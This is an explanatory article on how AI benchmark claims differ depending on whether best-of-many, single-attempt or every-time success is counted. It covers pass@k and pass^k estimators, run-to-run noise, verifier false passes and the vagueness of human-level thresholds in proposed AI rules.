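# Peak versus reliable performance in judging whether AI exceeds human experts

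## What it means to say an AI exceeds human experts

Researchers, companies and legislators often describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems by comparing them with people, saying that a system performs "at human level" or better than the experts in some field. This comparison is hard to make for the general-purpose systems now in wide use, because the same system may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at the identical task on another. Anyone who wants to say that such a system beats human experts has to decide whether to count the best performance it can produce in several tries, its usual performance, or the performance a user can depend on every time, because the three can differ greatly.

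### Why the same system gives different answers

Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then write by predicting what comes next. A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one, usually by a weighted random draw called sampling. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most likely token. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt should always produce the same output.

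An AI system can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, even at temperature zero, the setting at which a language model always picks the most likely next token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) studied agents, which are language models equipped with software that lets them take actions such as searching files and running commands. In one example, an agent built on Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, was asked twice at temperature zero to add a small feature to Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. At token 94, one run planned to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source code. That trivial difference led to different first commands. One run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program, while the other searched a whole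 directory and solved the task. Runs can differ at temperature zero because computers round numbers and servers group users' requests in ways that change the rounding, which is enough to change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens.

A model's score on the same task can vary between runs by more than the difference between a pass and a fail. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, one model's scores on three runs of a single task ranged from 0% to 68% of the available points, although the researchers reset the software to the same starting state each time. On an expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while a Gemini model rose from 0.10 to 0.70. Someone who saw only the first runs would have ranked Qwen far ahead, but Gemini was far ahead on the third.

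An attempt is one independent run of a system on a task, from start to final answer. The success probability, *p*, is the chance that one attempt succeeds. It depends on the system, the task and the settings, and changing the settings can change it considerably. When Bjarnason and colleagues raised one agent's temperature from zero to one, its average success rate across a set of programming tasks rose from about 20% to 31%. Nobody can observe *p* directly, and a single success shows only that it is above zero, which is why *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) calls for repeated runs of each task before anyone describes an agent as reliable.

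### Three readings of "exceeds"

A system with *p* = 0.3 on a task succeeds on a single attempt 30% of the time. If the same system makes ten independent attempts at the same task, all ten fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so at least one succeeds about 97% of the time. All ten succeed with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

Suppose a human expert completes this task 80% of the time. Does the AI exceed the expert?

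The AI arguably exceeds the expert on *peak performance*, the best result in a stated number of attempts, because it is more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts than the expert is in one. The expert is far ahead on *typical performance*, the result to expect from a single attempt, with a success rate of 80% against the AI's 30%. The expert is also ahead on *consistent performance*, success on every one of a stated number of attempts. The expert has only about a one in nine chance of succeeding ten times in a row, but that is still some 18,000 times the AI's chance.

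The "yes" deserves some suspicion because it compares ten tries by the AI with one by the expert. An expert who succeeds 80% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten independent tries. A claim about peak performance means little without the number of attempts and a decision about whether people should get the same number of tries, the same time or the same budget. A system with *p* = 0.01 will probably fail every time in ten attempts (its chance of at least one success is a little under 10%), but it has a better than 99% chance of at least one success in 500. Observers would therefore judge the same system incapable or nearly certain to succeed, depending on how many attempts their budget allowed.

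Peak performance is also useful in practice only when a person or a program can tell good results from bad. A 97% chance that at least one of ten answers is good does not help someone who cannot identify the good one. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, accordingly match the measure to the use. Counting the best of several attempts suits code generation or brainstorming, where a person can pick the best result. For agents that work unsupervised, they regard success on every attempt as the true test. The two measures can differ widely even for an agent that usually succeeds. In their example, an agent rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Over three attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 34% chance of succeeding every time.

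### From one task to a benchmark score

Published claims comparing AI with experts usually rest on benchmarks, which are collections of questions or tasks for measuring what models can do. A well-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which has 2,500 very hard academic questions. Another is SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, where an agent solves a problem if its fix passes automated tests. Researchers commonly run each task once and report the share solved. A SWE-Bench Verified score obtained this way combines 500 single attempts, each at a different task with its own probability of success.

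One consequence is that benchmark scores are noisy. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve agent configurations ten times each over all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts, and found that the score from a single pass could shift by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass chosen. A new model that beats its predecessor by two or three points may have done so by chance.

More runs reduce the noise in a system's average score, but the average still hides whether the system succeeds on the same tasks each time. Suppose two systems both score 30% on a hundred tasks. The first solves the same thirty tasks every time and never solves the rest, while the second has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If each system makes ten attempts at every task, the second solves about 97 tasks at least once, and the first solves thirty. If a task counts only when all ten attempts succeed,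 the first system still solves thirty and the second almost certainly solves none. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of accuracy figures in general, which cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

Real systems fall somewhere between these two. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding agent DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had the same *p* of 0.344, multiplying the probabilities would give about 88% and 0.5% for the last two figures. The actual spread is much narrower, so the agent must solve some tasks almost every time and many almost never, with luck deciding the tasks in between. Those middle tasks are the contested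 part of a comparison with experts, because they count in full when judging peak performance and hardly at all when judging reliable performance.

The choice between peak and reliable performance can also decide which of two systems looks better. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models, since superseded, three attempts at each of a range of office tasks and professional consultations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both passed 82.9% of tasks at least once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 67.8% all three times and Gemini 3.1 Pro 57.8%. If experts had passed 60% all three times (a hypothetical figure), only Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have exceeded them on that measure.

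### Inconsistency, worst cases and uneven ability

People use "unreliable" for at least three different faults, and the comparison with experts goes wrong when they blur together.

Inconsistency is variation in an AI's results when it repeats the same task under the same conditions. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the hardest variants of the task, including inputs that an opponent has chosen to make it fail. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction, using "reliability" for consistent performance across repetitions and "robustness" for success under disturbance. Rabanser and colleagues also separate the two. As an example of a disturbance, they describe a customer-service agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but has trouble with "end my plan". Such an agent could be perfectly consistent, succeeding on a hundred repetitions of the first wording and failing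 on a hundred repetitions of the second, so repeating only the first would not reveal the weakness.

An agent can be consistent and still be bad at a task. The outcome score that Rabanser and colleagues use gives full marks to an agent that fails a task every time, because its behaviour never varies. That suits their aim of measuring reliability separately from ability. Anyone comparing AI with experts wants consistent success, which is harder to achieve than consistency alone.

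The study covers natural variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, which matter for worst-case claims. A system that handles 99 of 100 ordinary paraphrases may still score zero in the worst case. Ordinary customers would encounter the failing wording only by chance, but an opponent can search for it and use it repeatedly.

Difficult conditions can make an AI less consistent. Ye and colleagues made a growing share of their agents' calls to simulated services fail or stall, up to 60%. The share of tasks that an agent passed at least once in three attempts barely changed, but the share it passed all three times fell by as much as 24 percentage points. A tester who recorded only the best of three attempts would have concluded that the faults did almost no harm.

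An uneven system may be strong in one field and weak in another, however consistent it is within each. In the same study, GPT-5.4 passed 54.5% of document and image tasks on all three attempts but only 11.5% of video tasks, and a different model led in each of the three visual fields. Researchers call this pattern the "jagged frontier". *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) points out that models good enough to assist with computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, still fail at tasks as easy as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Extra attempts do not help when a system lacks an ability entirely, because if *p* is zero, every attempt fails.

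The physicist Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that there is no single "human level" for an AI to reach, because people differ enormously in what they can do and a machine's mix of abilities need not resemble anyone's. Even after deciding which people and tasks to include in the comparison, a legislator would still need to specify how often the AI must succeed.

### Why the choice matters for rules about AI

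A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a law, treaty or company policy imposes a ban or extra duties. Several proposed thresholds are defined by comparison with human performance. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Neither the official summary of the bill nor the petition specifies how often a system must succeed or how many attempts it may have. Aguirre is slightly more specific, writing that AI at expert level would make dumb mistakes "rarely (though still occasionally)",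 but a regulator could not test for that without a number.

Because of this vagueness, two regulators could reach opposite conclusions about the same system and both claim to be applying the same words. If a system has *p* = 0.3 on a wide range of problems that leading experts solve half the time, a regulator who counts the best of ten attempts would find it above the experts and ban it, while one who counts single attempts would find it well below them. Existing law does not settle the matter. El Filali and Bedar note that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them by standardised protocols but offers little guidance on what an evaluation should contain.

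Whether peak or reliable performance matters more may depend on the purpose of the threshold. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, yet unacceptable on its own. In that case, the failures determine whether the agent is good enough. But if a threshold exists to stop someone from obtaining a dangerous result that they need only once, failures on 10% of tasks offer little protection, and even a system that fails nine times in ten might cross the threshold. Whether that reasoning holds depends on how easily people can repeat attempts and recognise the successes, and on how much harm the failures do.

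## How best-of-many, single-attempt and every-time success are measured

Peak, typical and consistent performance each have a standard statistic. All three use each task's success probability *p* and assume that attempts are independent.

Researchers measure typical performance with pass@1, the probability *p* that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. This is the share of tasks that the system will solve, on average, if it tries each one once. They measure peak performance with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so each task contributes 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ to the average. They measure consistent performance with pass^k (read "pass to the k"), the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, which is the average of *p*ᵏ over tasks.

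When *k* is 1, the three statistics are equal. As *k* grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

### Where the measures came from

Pass@k comes from research on models that write computer programs. A programmer who asks a model for ten versions of a function can run them all through automated tests and keep one that passes, so a model that is right one time in ten may still be useful. Kulal and colleagues scored systems this way in 2019, counting a problem as solved if any of *k* generated programs passed every test. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that this method gives noisy results. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, replaced it with a more precise calculation based on more attempts. That version became standard for code and later for mathematics. According to *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar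 and colleagues, 2025), it has also spread to safety tests, including attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

Customer-service agents need to succeed consistently, so one success in eight attempts is of little use. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could help a customer, played by another language model, while following a company's rules. A program checked whether each attempt left the company's database in the correct state. The paper introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

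### Estimating them from a limited number of runs

Evaluators run the system *n* times on a task and count the successes, *c*. They estimate *p* as *c*/*n* and average this over tasks to get pass@1. For the other two measures, the "plug-in" method of substituting *c*/*n* for *p* in the formulas gives biased estimates.

A better method works like drawing cards. Write the result of each of the *n* runs on a card, then draw *k* cards at random without putting any back. The number of possible hands is C(*n*, *k*), which stands for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A hand made up entirely of failures has to come from the *n* − *c* failed runs, so there are C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those. The share of hands that contain at least one success is the estimate of pass@k for the task:

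1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The share of hands that contain only successes is the estimate of pass^k:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

These estimators are unbiased, meaning that if many evaluators repeated the whole experiment, their estimates would average to the true value. This holds because any set of *k* different runs is a set of *k* independent attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Averaging over all possible sets of *k* runs makes the estimate steadier without changing its expected value.

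Suppose an agent succeeds in 4 of 20 runs and an evaluator wants pass@5. Of the 15,504 possible sets of five runs, 4,368 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 4,368/15,504, or 0.718. Inserting the observed success rate, *c*/*n* = 0.2, into 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ instead gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.672.

The two answers differ because the plug-in formula can count the same run more than once, although a repeated run gives no information about what another attempt would have done. The formula keeps the chance of drawing a failure at 16/20, as if each run were put back after it was drawn. Without replacement, the chance falls with each failure drawn, from 16/20 to 15/19, 14/18, 13/17 and 12/16, and the product of these is smaller than 0.8⁵.

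The plug-in method is biased, even though its answer of 0.672 is correct if *p* is 0.2. An agent with that success rate will often succeed two or six times in 20 runs instead of four. The curve of pass@5 against *p* flattens as *p* rises, so an unlucky count lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky one raises it. Over many repeats of the 20-run experiment, the plug-in method averages about 0.632, while the card method averages 0.672. Chen and colleagues warned against the plug-in method for this reason.

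For pass^k, the plug-in estimate is too high on average rather than too low, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. For an agent with 16 successes in 20 runs, the plug-in method estimates pass^5 at 0.328, while the card method gives 0.282. The plug-in method therefore understates peak performance and overstates consistent performance, which hides part of the gap between them.

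### What an average hides

The formulas show how far two systems with the same pass@1 can differ on the other two measures. If system A has *p* = 0.5 on every task in a benchmark, and system B always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| System B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A and B are the extreme cases. For a given pass@1, a system like A, with the same *p* on every task, has the highest peak performance and the lowest consistent performance. For a system like B, which always or never solves a given task, extra attempts change neither. A published pass@1 of 50% is therefore compatible with any pass@10 between 50% and 99.9%, and applying the formulas to the published average gives the right answer only for a system like A.

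An evaluator who runs each task once cannot tell the two systems apart, because both will score about 50%. Running each task twice is enough to separate them, since A will pass both times on about a quarter of the tasks and B on half. Repeating a whole benchmark of 500 tasks would also help distinguish them, because A's score would vary between runs with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about 2.2 percentage points, while B's would not change.

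### Results from Thinkingbox

Current models are spread widely between these extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 routine business tasks, such as refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to a system. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, looks up records and company policy, and changes the records where the policy allows it. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, and any wrong, missing or extra change fails the attempt. On 30 of the tasks, the agent's last message must also meet set requirements. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times, starting from the same restored database each time, for a total of 10,140 attempts per model.

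The table gives the results for the seven models with the highest pass@1.

| Model | pass@1 | Passed at least once in 20 runs | Passed all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
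| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

The ranking depends heavily on the measure. Of the 18 models, Kimi-K3 ranks first on passing at least once, sixth on pass@1 and seventh on passing every time. GPT-6 Astra ranks eleventh, fifth and second on the same measures. Their pass@1 scores are about one point apart, so pass@1 alone doesn't show how much they differ. GPT-6 Astra is closer to system B, with many tasks it always gets right and 147 it never solved, while Kimi-K3 is closer to system A.

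The last column counts only tasks that a model passed in all 20 runs, which is what the unbiased estimator gives when *k* equals *n*. Li and colleagues used the plug-in method for their pass^20 figures because the unbiased estimate for a task falls to zero after a single failure and so separates weak models poorly. This makes most of their figures higher than the strict count. For example, Kimi-K3 gets 17.6% instead of 13.4%. Their figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.5%, matches the strict count, so comparing it with their plug-in figures for other models would understate its lead.

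Some of the failures may come from the test rather than the agents. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the customer and words its replies differently from run to run. Li and colleagues had two other models check 19,390 of these replies. The check flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags in a sample. The share flagged was 10.4% in conversations with GPT-5.4 and 1.7% in those with Claude Opus 5. Technical errors also count as failures. One spoiled conversation in twenty barely affects pass@1 but ends the model's perfect record on that task, so part of GPT-5.4's shortfall in the last column may come from the test. On the other hand, the simulated customers are always cooperative, unlike real ones, and the results are not a guide to worst-case performance.

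A high score for passing at least once is also hard to turn into finished work here, because failed attempts can look like successful ones. In 81% of failed attempts by twelve of the models, the agent changed some record and ended normally, so a manager who checked only that the agent had acted and finished would have accepted them.

Coding agents show a similar drop with far fewer repetitions. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three attempts at each of 284 software tasks, which involved answering questions about a large program, writing tests for it or reorganising its code. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's own coding tool, solved 43.5% of tasks on an average attempt and 29.2% on all three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 31.6% to 14.4%. If every task had the same *p* of 0.435, GPT-5.4 would have solved only about 8% on all three attempts, so much of its success again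 comes from tasks that it solves dependably.

Training can raise a model's single-attempt success rate while leaving its best-of-many rate almost unchanged. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further on separate tasks of the same kind, rewarding attempts that passed the checks, and its pass@1 on Thinkingbox rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions over repeated attempts. The difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant with five attempts per task and had almost vanished with twenty, but the trained version still scored higher on pass^k. They conclude that training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve some of the time. A regulator who tracked only the best of twenty attempts would have seen almost no progress, even though the model had become considerably more useful to an employer who wanted the job done the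 first time.

### Noise in the scores

Bjarnason and colleagues found that their coding agents' scores shifted by several points between identical passes through a benchmark, and they calculated how many passes an evaluator needs to detect a real improvement. With the typical variation they observed, having an 80% chance of detecting a gain of two percentage points at the usual 5% significance level takes about 9 passes with each agent. A one-point gain takes 36 passes, and a ten-point gain takes only one. In one configuration, setting the temperature to zero even increased the standard deviation, from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

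More passes make the score on a particular set of tasks more precise, but they cannot make up for having too few tasks. The distinction matters for any claim that a system exceeds experts in a whole field, because the benchmark is then only a sample of the field's work. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of a benchmark average, when it serves as an estimate for the wider field, as

(variance of *p* between tasks + average of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / number of tasks

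Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as *n* grows. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error (the expected size of the estimate's error) was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which made the estimate look almost three times as precise as it was. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the field. If they are mostly the easy parts of a job, adding more runs or more tasks of the same sort will not correct the score.

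Each measure needs its own uncertainty estimate, because two models can be close on one measure and far apart on another. On Thinkingbox, the two leading models are effectively tied on single attempts, with Claude Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.4 by 1.1 points on pass@1 and standard errors of 1.9 and 1.6 points. But Claude Opus 5 was more consistent, passing 241 tasks on every attempt compared with 128 for GPT-5.4.

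### The case against pass@k

Hariri and colleagues argue against using pass@k to rank models. They ran 20 open models 80 times on each problem from four mathematics competitions and measured how many runs different scoring methods needed to produce a stable ranking. In a comparison of eleven of the models, ranking by average accuracy took about 44 runs on problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, while the best version of pass@k took about 70. On the Brown University Math Olympiad, they took about 27 and 49 runs. The researchers argue that pass@k costs more because it needs more runs, and that its rankings are less trustworthy.

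Hariri and colleagues propose an alternative that estimates *p*, a model's chance of solving a given task in one run. It starts by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimate is (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Averaging over tasks gives the model's score and a credible interval, a range that contains the true average with a stated probability. An evaluator declares a winner only if the models' intervals do not overlap. Hariri and colleagues prove that the scores alone always rank models in the same order as average accuracy.

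The advice about intervals is sound. In one of their simulations, two models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. After 80 runs, their method ranked the two correctly only 84% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence took about 200 runs, while many published rankings are based on a single run.

The argument against pass@k itself is much weaker, because Hariri and colleagues test every method against a "gold standard" ranking by average accuracy over all 80 runs, which is a ranking by pass@1. Naturally, pass@1 reaches that ranking in fewer runs than a statistic that measures something else, so their experiment cannot show that pass@k is bad at measuring peak performance. Systems A and B tie on average accuracy regardless of the number of runs, yet pass@10 is right to separate them. On Thinkingbox, Kimi-K3 rises from sixth place on pass@1 to first on pass@20. It solved 476 tasks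 at least once, compared with 401 for Claude Opus 5, and the 95% intervals are far apart, yet the "gold standard" would count its rise as an error. Milletarì and Kundu take the more defensible position that the three measures measure different things and cannot replace one another.

The complaint about noise does hold when *n* is barely larger than *k*. With exactly five runs of a task, the estimate of pass@5 can only be 0 or 1. If *p* is 0.2, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.47 with five runs and 0.19 with 20. Errors as large as 0.47 do not average out well over a competition with 30 problems. Published figures also differ in how many runs they use. For example, *PythonSaga* reports that the team behind StarCoder, a coding model, used 200 runs per problem for open models and 20 for models it reached through a paid service. The unbiased estimator makes such scores comparable on average,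 but those based on 20 runs are less precise.

### Rare successes and rare failures

A system that fails a task many times in a row may still be able to do it. If its success probability is *p*, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the largest plausible *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

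After 20 failures in a row, *p* may still be as high as 14% (the approximation gives 15%). A system with a 14% chance of success per attempt would almost certainly succeed at least once in another 50 attempts. Ruling out a *p* above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. These numbers apply to each task separately and assume the tester uses the system as well as a determined user would.

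The usual formulas do not reflect this uncertainty. When *c* is zero, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every *k* up to *n*, and so is the estimated standard error. Milletarì and Kundu caution against reading this as proof that *p* is zero. Claude Opus 5 failed all 20 attempts on 106 of the Thinkingbox tasks. A thousand attempts would solve virtually all of these tasks if its success probability on each is 1%, but none if it is zero. Its pass@1000 could therefore lie anywhere from about 79% to nearly 100%, and the 20 runs cannot narrow that range. Any forecast for a *k* larger than *n* depends on an assumption about the tasks the system has not yet solved. A rule meant to stop people who can afford thousands of attempts would need either far more testing than this or a wide safety margin.

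An agent that passes a task 20 times out of 20 may still fail it 14% of the time. To support a claim of 99.9% reliability on one task, it would have to pass about 3,000 times in a row. Testing all 507 Thinkingbox tasks this way would take about 1.5 million attempts per model.

Pooling results across tasks to avoid the cost of more runs can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks in all 20 runs, which adds up to 4,820 successes without a failure and would put its failure rate below about 3/4,820, or 0.07%. But those tasks were selected because they had no failures in those runs, and some of them passed every time by luck. A task with a 95% success probability has a 36% chance of producing 20 successes in a row. An unbiased estimate would need fresh runs of the same 241 tasks. Even if none of those runs failed, they would limit only the average failure rate,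 and the agent could still fail much more often on a few tasks.

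## How repeated attempts become usable results

A high pass@k is of little use unless someone can find the right answer among the attempts. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much can be lost at this step. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. It reached the right answer at least once on 82.9% of the problems within 100 attempts and on 98.4% within 10,000. They also tried three automatic methods of choosing one final answer per problem. Even with the method that gained most from the extra attempts, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

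### Finding the right attempt

A verifier is any check, by a person, a program or a proof checker, that separates good results from bad ones. The value of a rare success depends largely on the kind of verifier available for the task.

Mathematics has the best ways to check repeated attempts. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from the rules, so it rejects wrong proofs however many a model produces. A person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. After that, a proof found once in a million attempts is as usable as one found once in two, though it costs more to find.

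Software tests are weaker because they try a program on a limited set of inputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers. Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues checked 122 problems from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, and found that on 35 of them the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

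For some tasks, a program can measure the quality of a result directly, for example by timing a piece of code or calculating the length of a delivery route, and the user can keep the attempt with the best score. This is less reliable when the score is an estimate, because the highest score may go to the answer whose quality is most overestimated. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined a score that combines the verdicts of many AI verifiers. Choosing the top-scoring answer gave the right result on 86–93% of a set of mathematics problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when relying on a single AI judge.

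Majority voting takes the most common final answer from many attempts, so it needs no outside check. It works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If 20% of attempts reach the right answer and 30% agree on the same wrong one, a vote over a thousand attempts will almost certainly return the wrong one, even though pass@1000, the chance that at least one attempt is right, is practically 100%. Voting therefore makes a model more consistent on problems it usually gets right, but discards the right answers it reaches only rarely.

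Experts can check work that no program can, but they are slow. If one attempt in a thousand is right, an expert has to read a thousand on average to find a right one. At ten minutes each, that takes about 167 hours, or four working weeks, and the expert must not miss the right one. Expert review is practical when successes are common or when a faster check has already removed most of the failures.

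### The arithmetic of false passes

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are right, and a verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts all 100 right answers and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong. If it accepts only 0.01% of wrong answers, about one gets through, and about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong.

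Accepted answers are reliable only if the false-pass rate is small compared with the success probability, so "99.99% accurate" means little unless we know how rare successes are. If only one attempt in 10,000 is right, a false-pass rate of 0.01% leaves about half of the accepted answers wrong.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for the effect of extra attempts. Let *τ* be the chance that the verifier passes a right answer and *f* the chance that it passes a wrong one. An attempt then passes with probability *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the user makes *N* attempts and picks at random among those that pass, the chance of ending up with a right answer is

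(*τp* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which extra attempts do not change. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. The product therefore cannot exceed the first factor. The table applies the formula to the example above, with *p* = 1% and *τ* = 1.

| Attempts | At least one is right | User gets a right answer, *f* = 1% | User gets a right answer, *f* = 0.01% |
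|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.5% | 63.1% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 50.3% | 99.0% |

The two verifiers are almost equally good with ten attempts, but with a thousand, a user relying on the weaker one loses half of the successes counted in pass@k.

A success found after a long search also deserves more suspicion than one found quickly. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a version of this for tasks where only one answer in *N* passes the verifier. With a false-pass rate of 0.1%, for example, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong on a task where one attempt in ten passes, and about 10% where one in a hundred passes. On a task where one in a thousand passes, false passes alone would explain every acceptance. Human experts re-marked accepted answers and found that the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts needed, and AI judges underestimated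 it.

A second verifier would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two independent checks that each pass 1% of wrong answers would together pass only 0.01%. In practice, a plausible mistake tends to fool several judges at once. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one helped very little, because it raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% as well as that of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. On the GPQA science questions, nine judgements cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 attempts per question, raised the user's success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

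Wrongly rejecting a right answer is usually less serious, because the user can try again. But it does matter when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data on a coding agent, filtering single attempts through an AI verifier lowered the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%. It matters even more if the verifier rejects every right answer to a task, because then no number of attempts will succeed. Stroebl and colleagues raised this possibility without knowing whether it happened in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests verifiers written by AI models, indicates that it does. In one batch of 222 verifiers, about a third rejected every answer, right or wrong, and these accounted for more than 93% of the false rejections.

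### Can a weak model catch up by trying more often?

A cheap model with many attempts cannot always replace an expensive one with a single attempt. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They generated at least 200 solutions per task with each model, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran these against a much larger hidden set of tests. Solutions from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For several models, the kept solutions were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of extra attempts would have let those models catch up.

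They also asked how many attempts a user should make when attempts are free but wrong answers do harm. When a wrong answer that passed the check did four times as much harm as a right answer did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. More attempts made things worse because the easy tasks are solved almost at once, leaving hard ones on which an answer that passes is more likely to be wrong. When the harm was great enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all. The numbers depend on the ratio of harm to benefit and varied a good deal between models. None of this applies when a proof checker verifies the answers.

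Iyengar repeated the comparison with 17 models. The tests passed only 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This finding and the previous one can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A weak model's errors are often crude and easy to catch, but it makes so many that those the tests miss form a large share of its accepted answers. If, hypothetically, the weak model were right 5% of the time and the strong one 85%, then at Iyengar's false-pass rates about 22% of the weak model's accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

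A fixed set of tests may therefore catch nearly all of an old model's mistakes but miss a third of a new one's, so users need to measure the tests' false-pass rate again whenever the model changes.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

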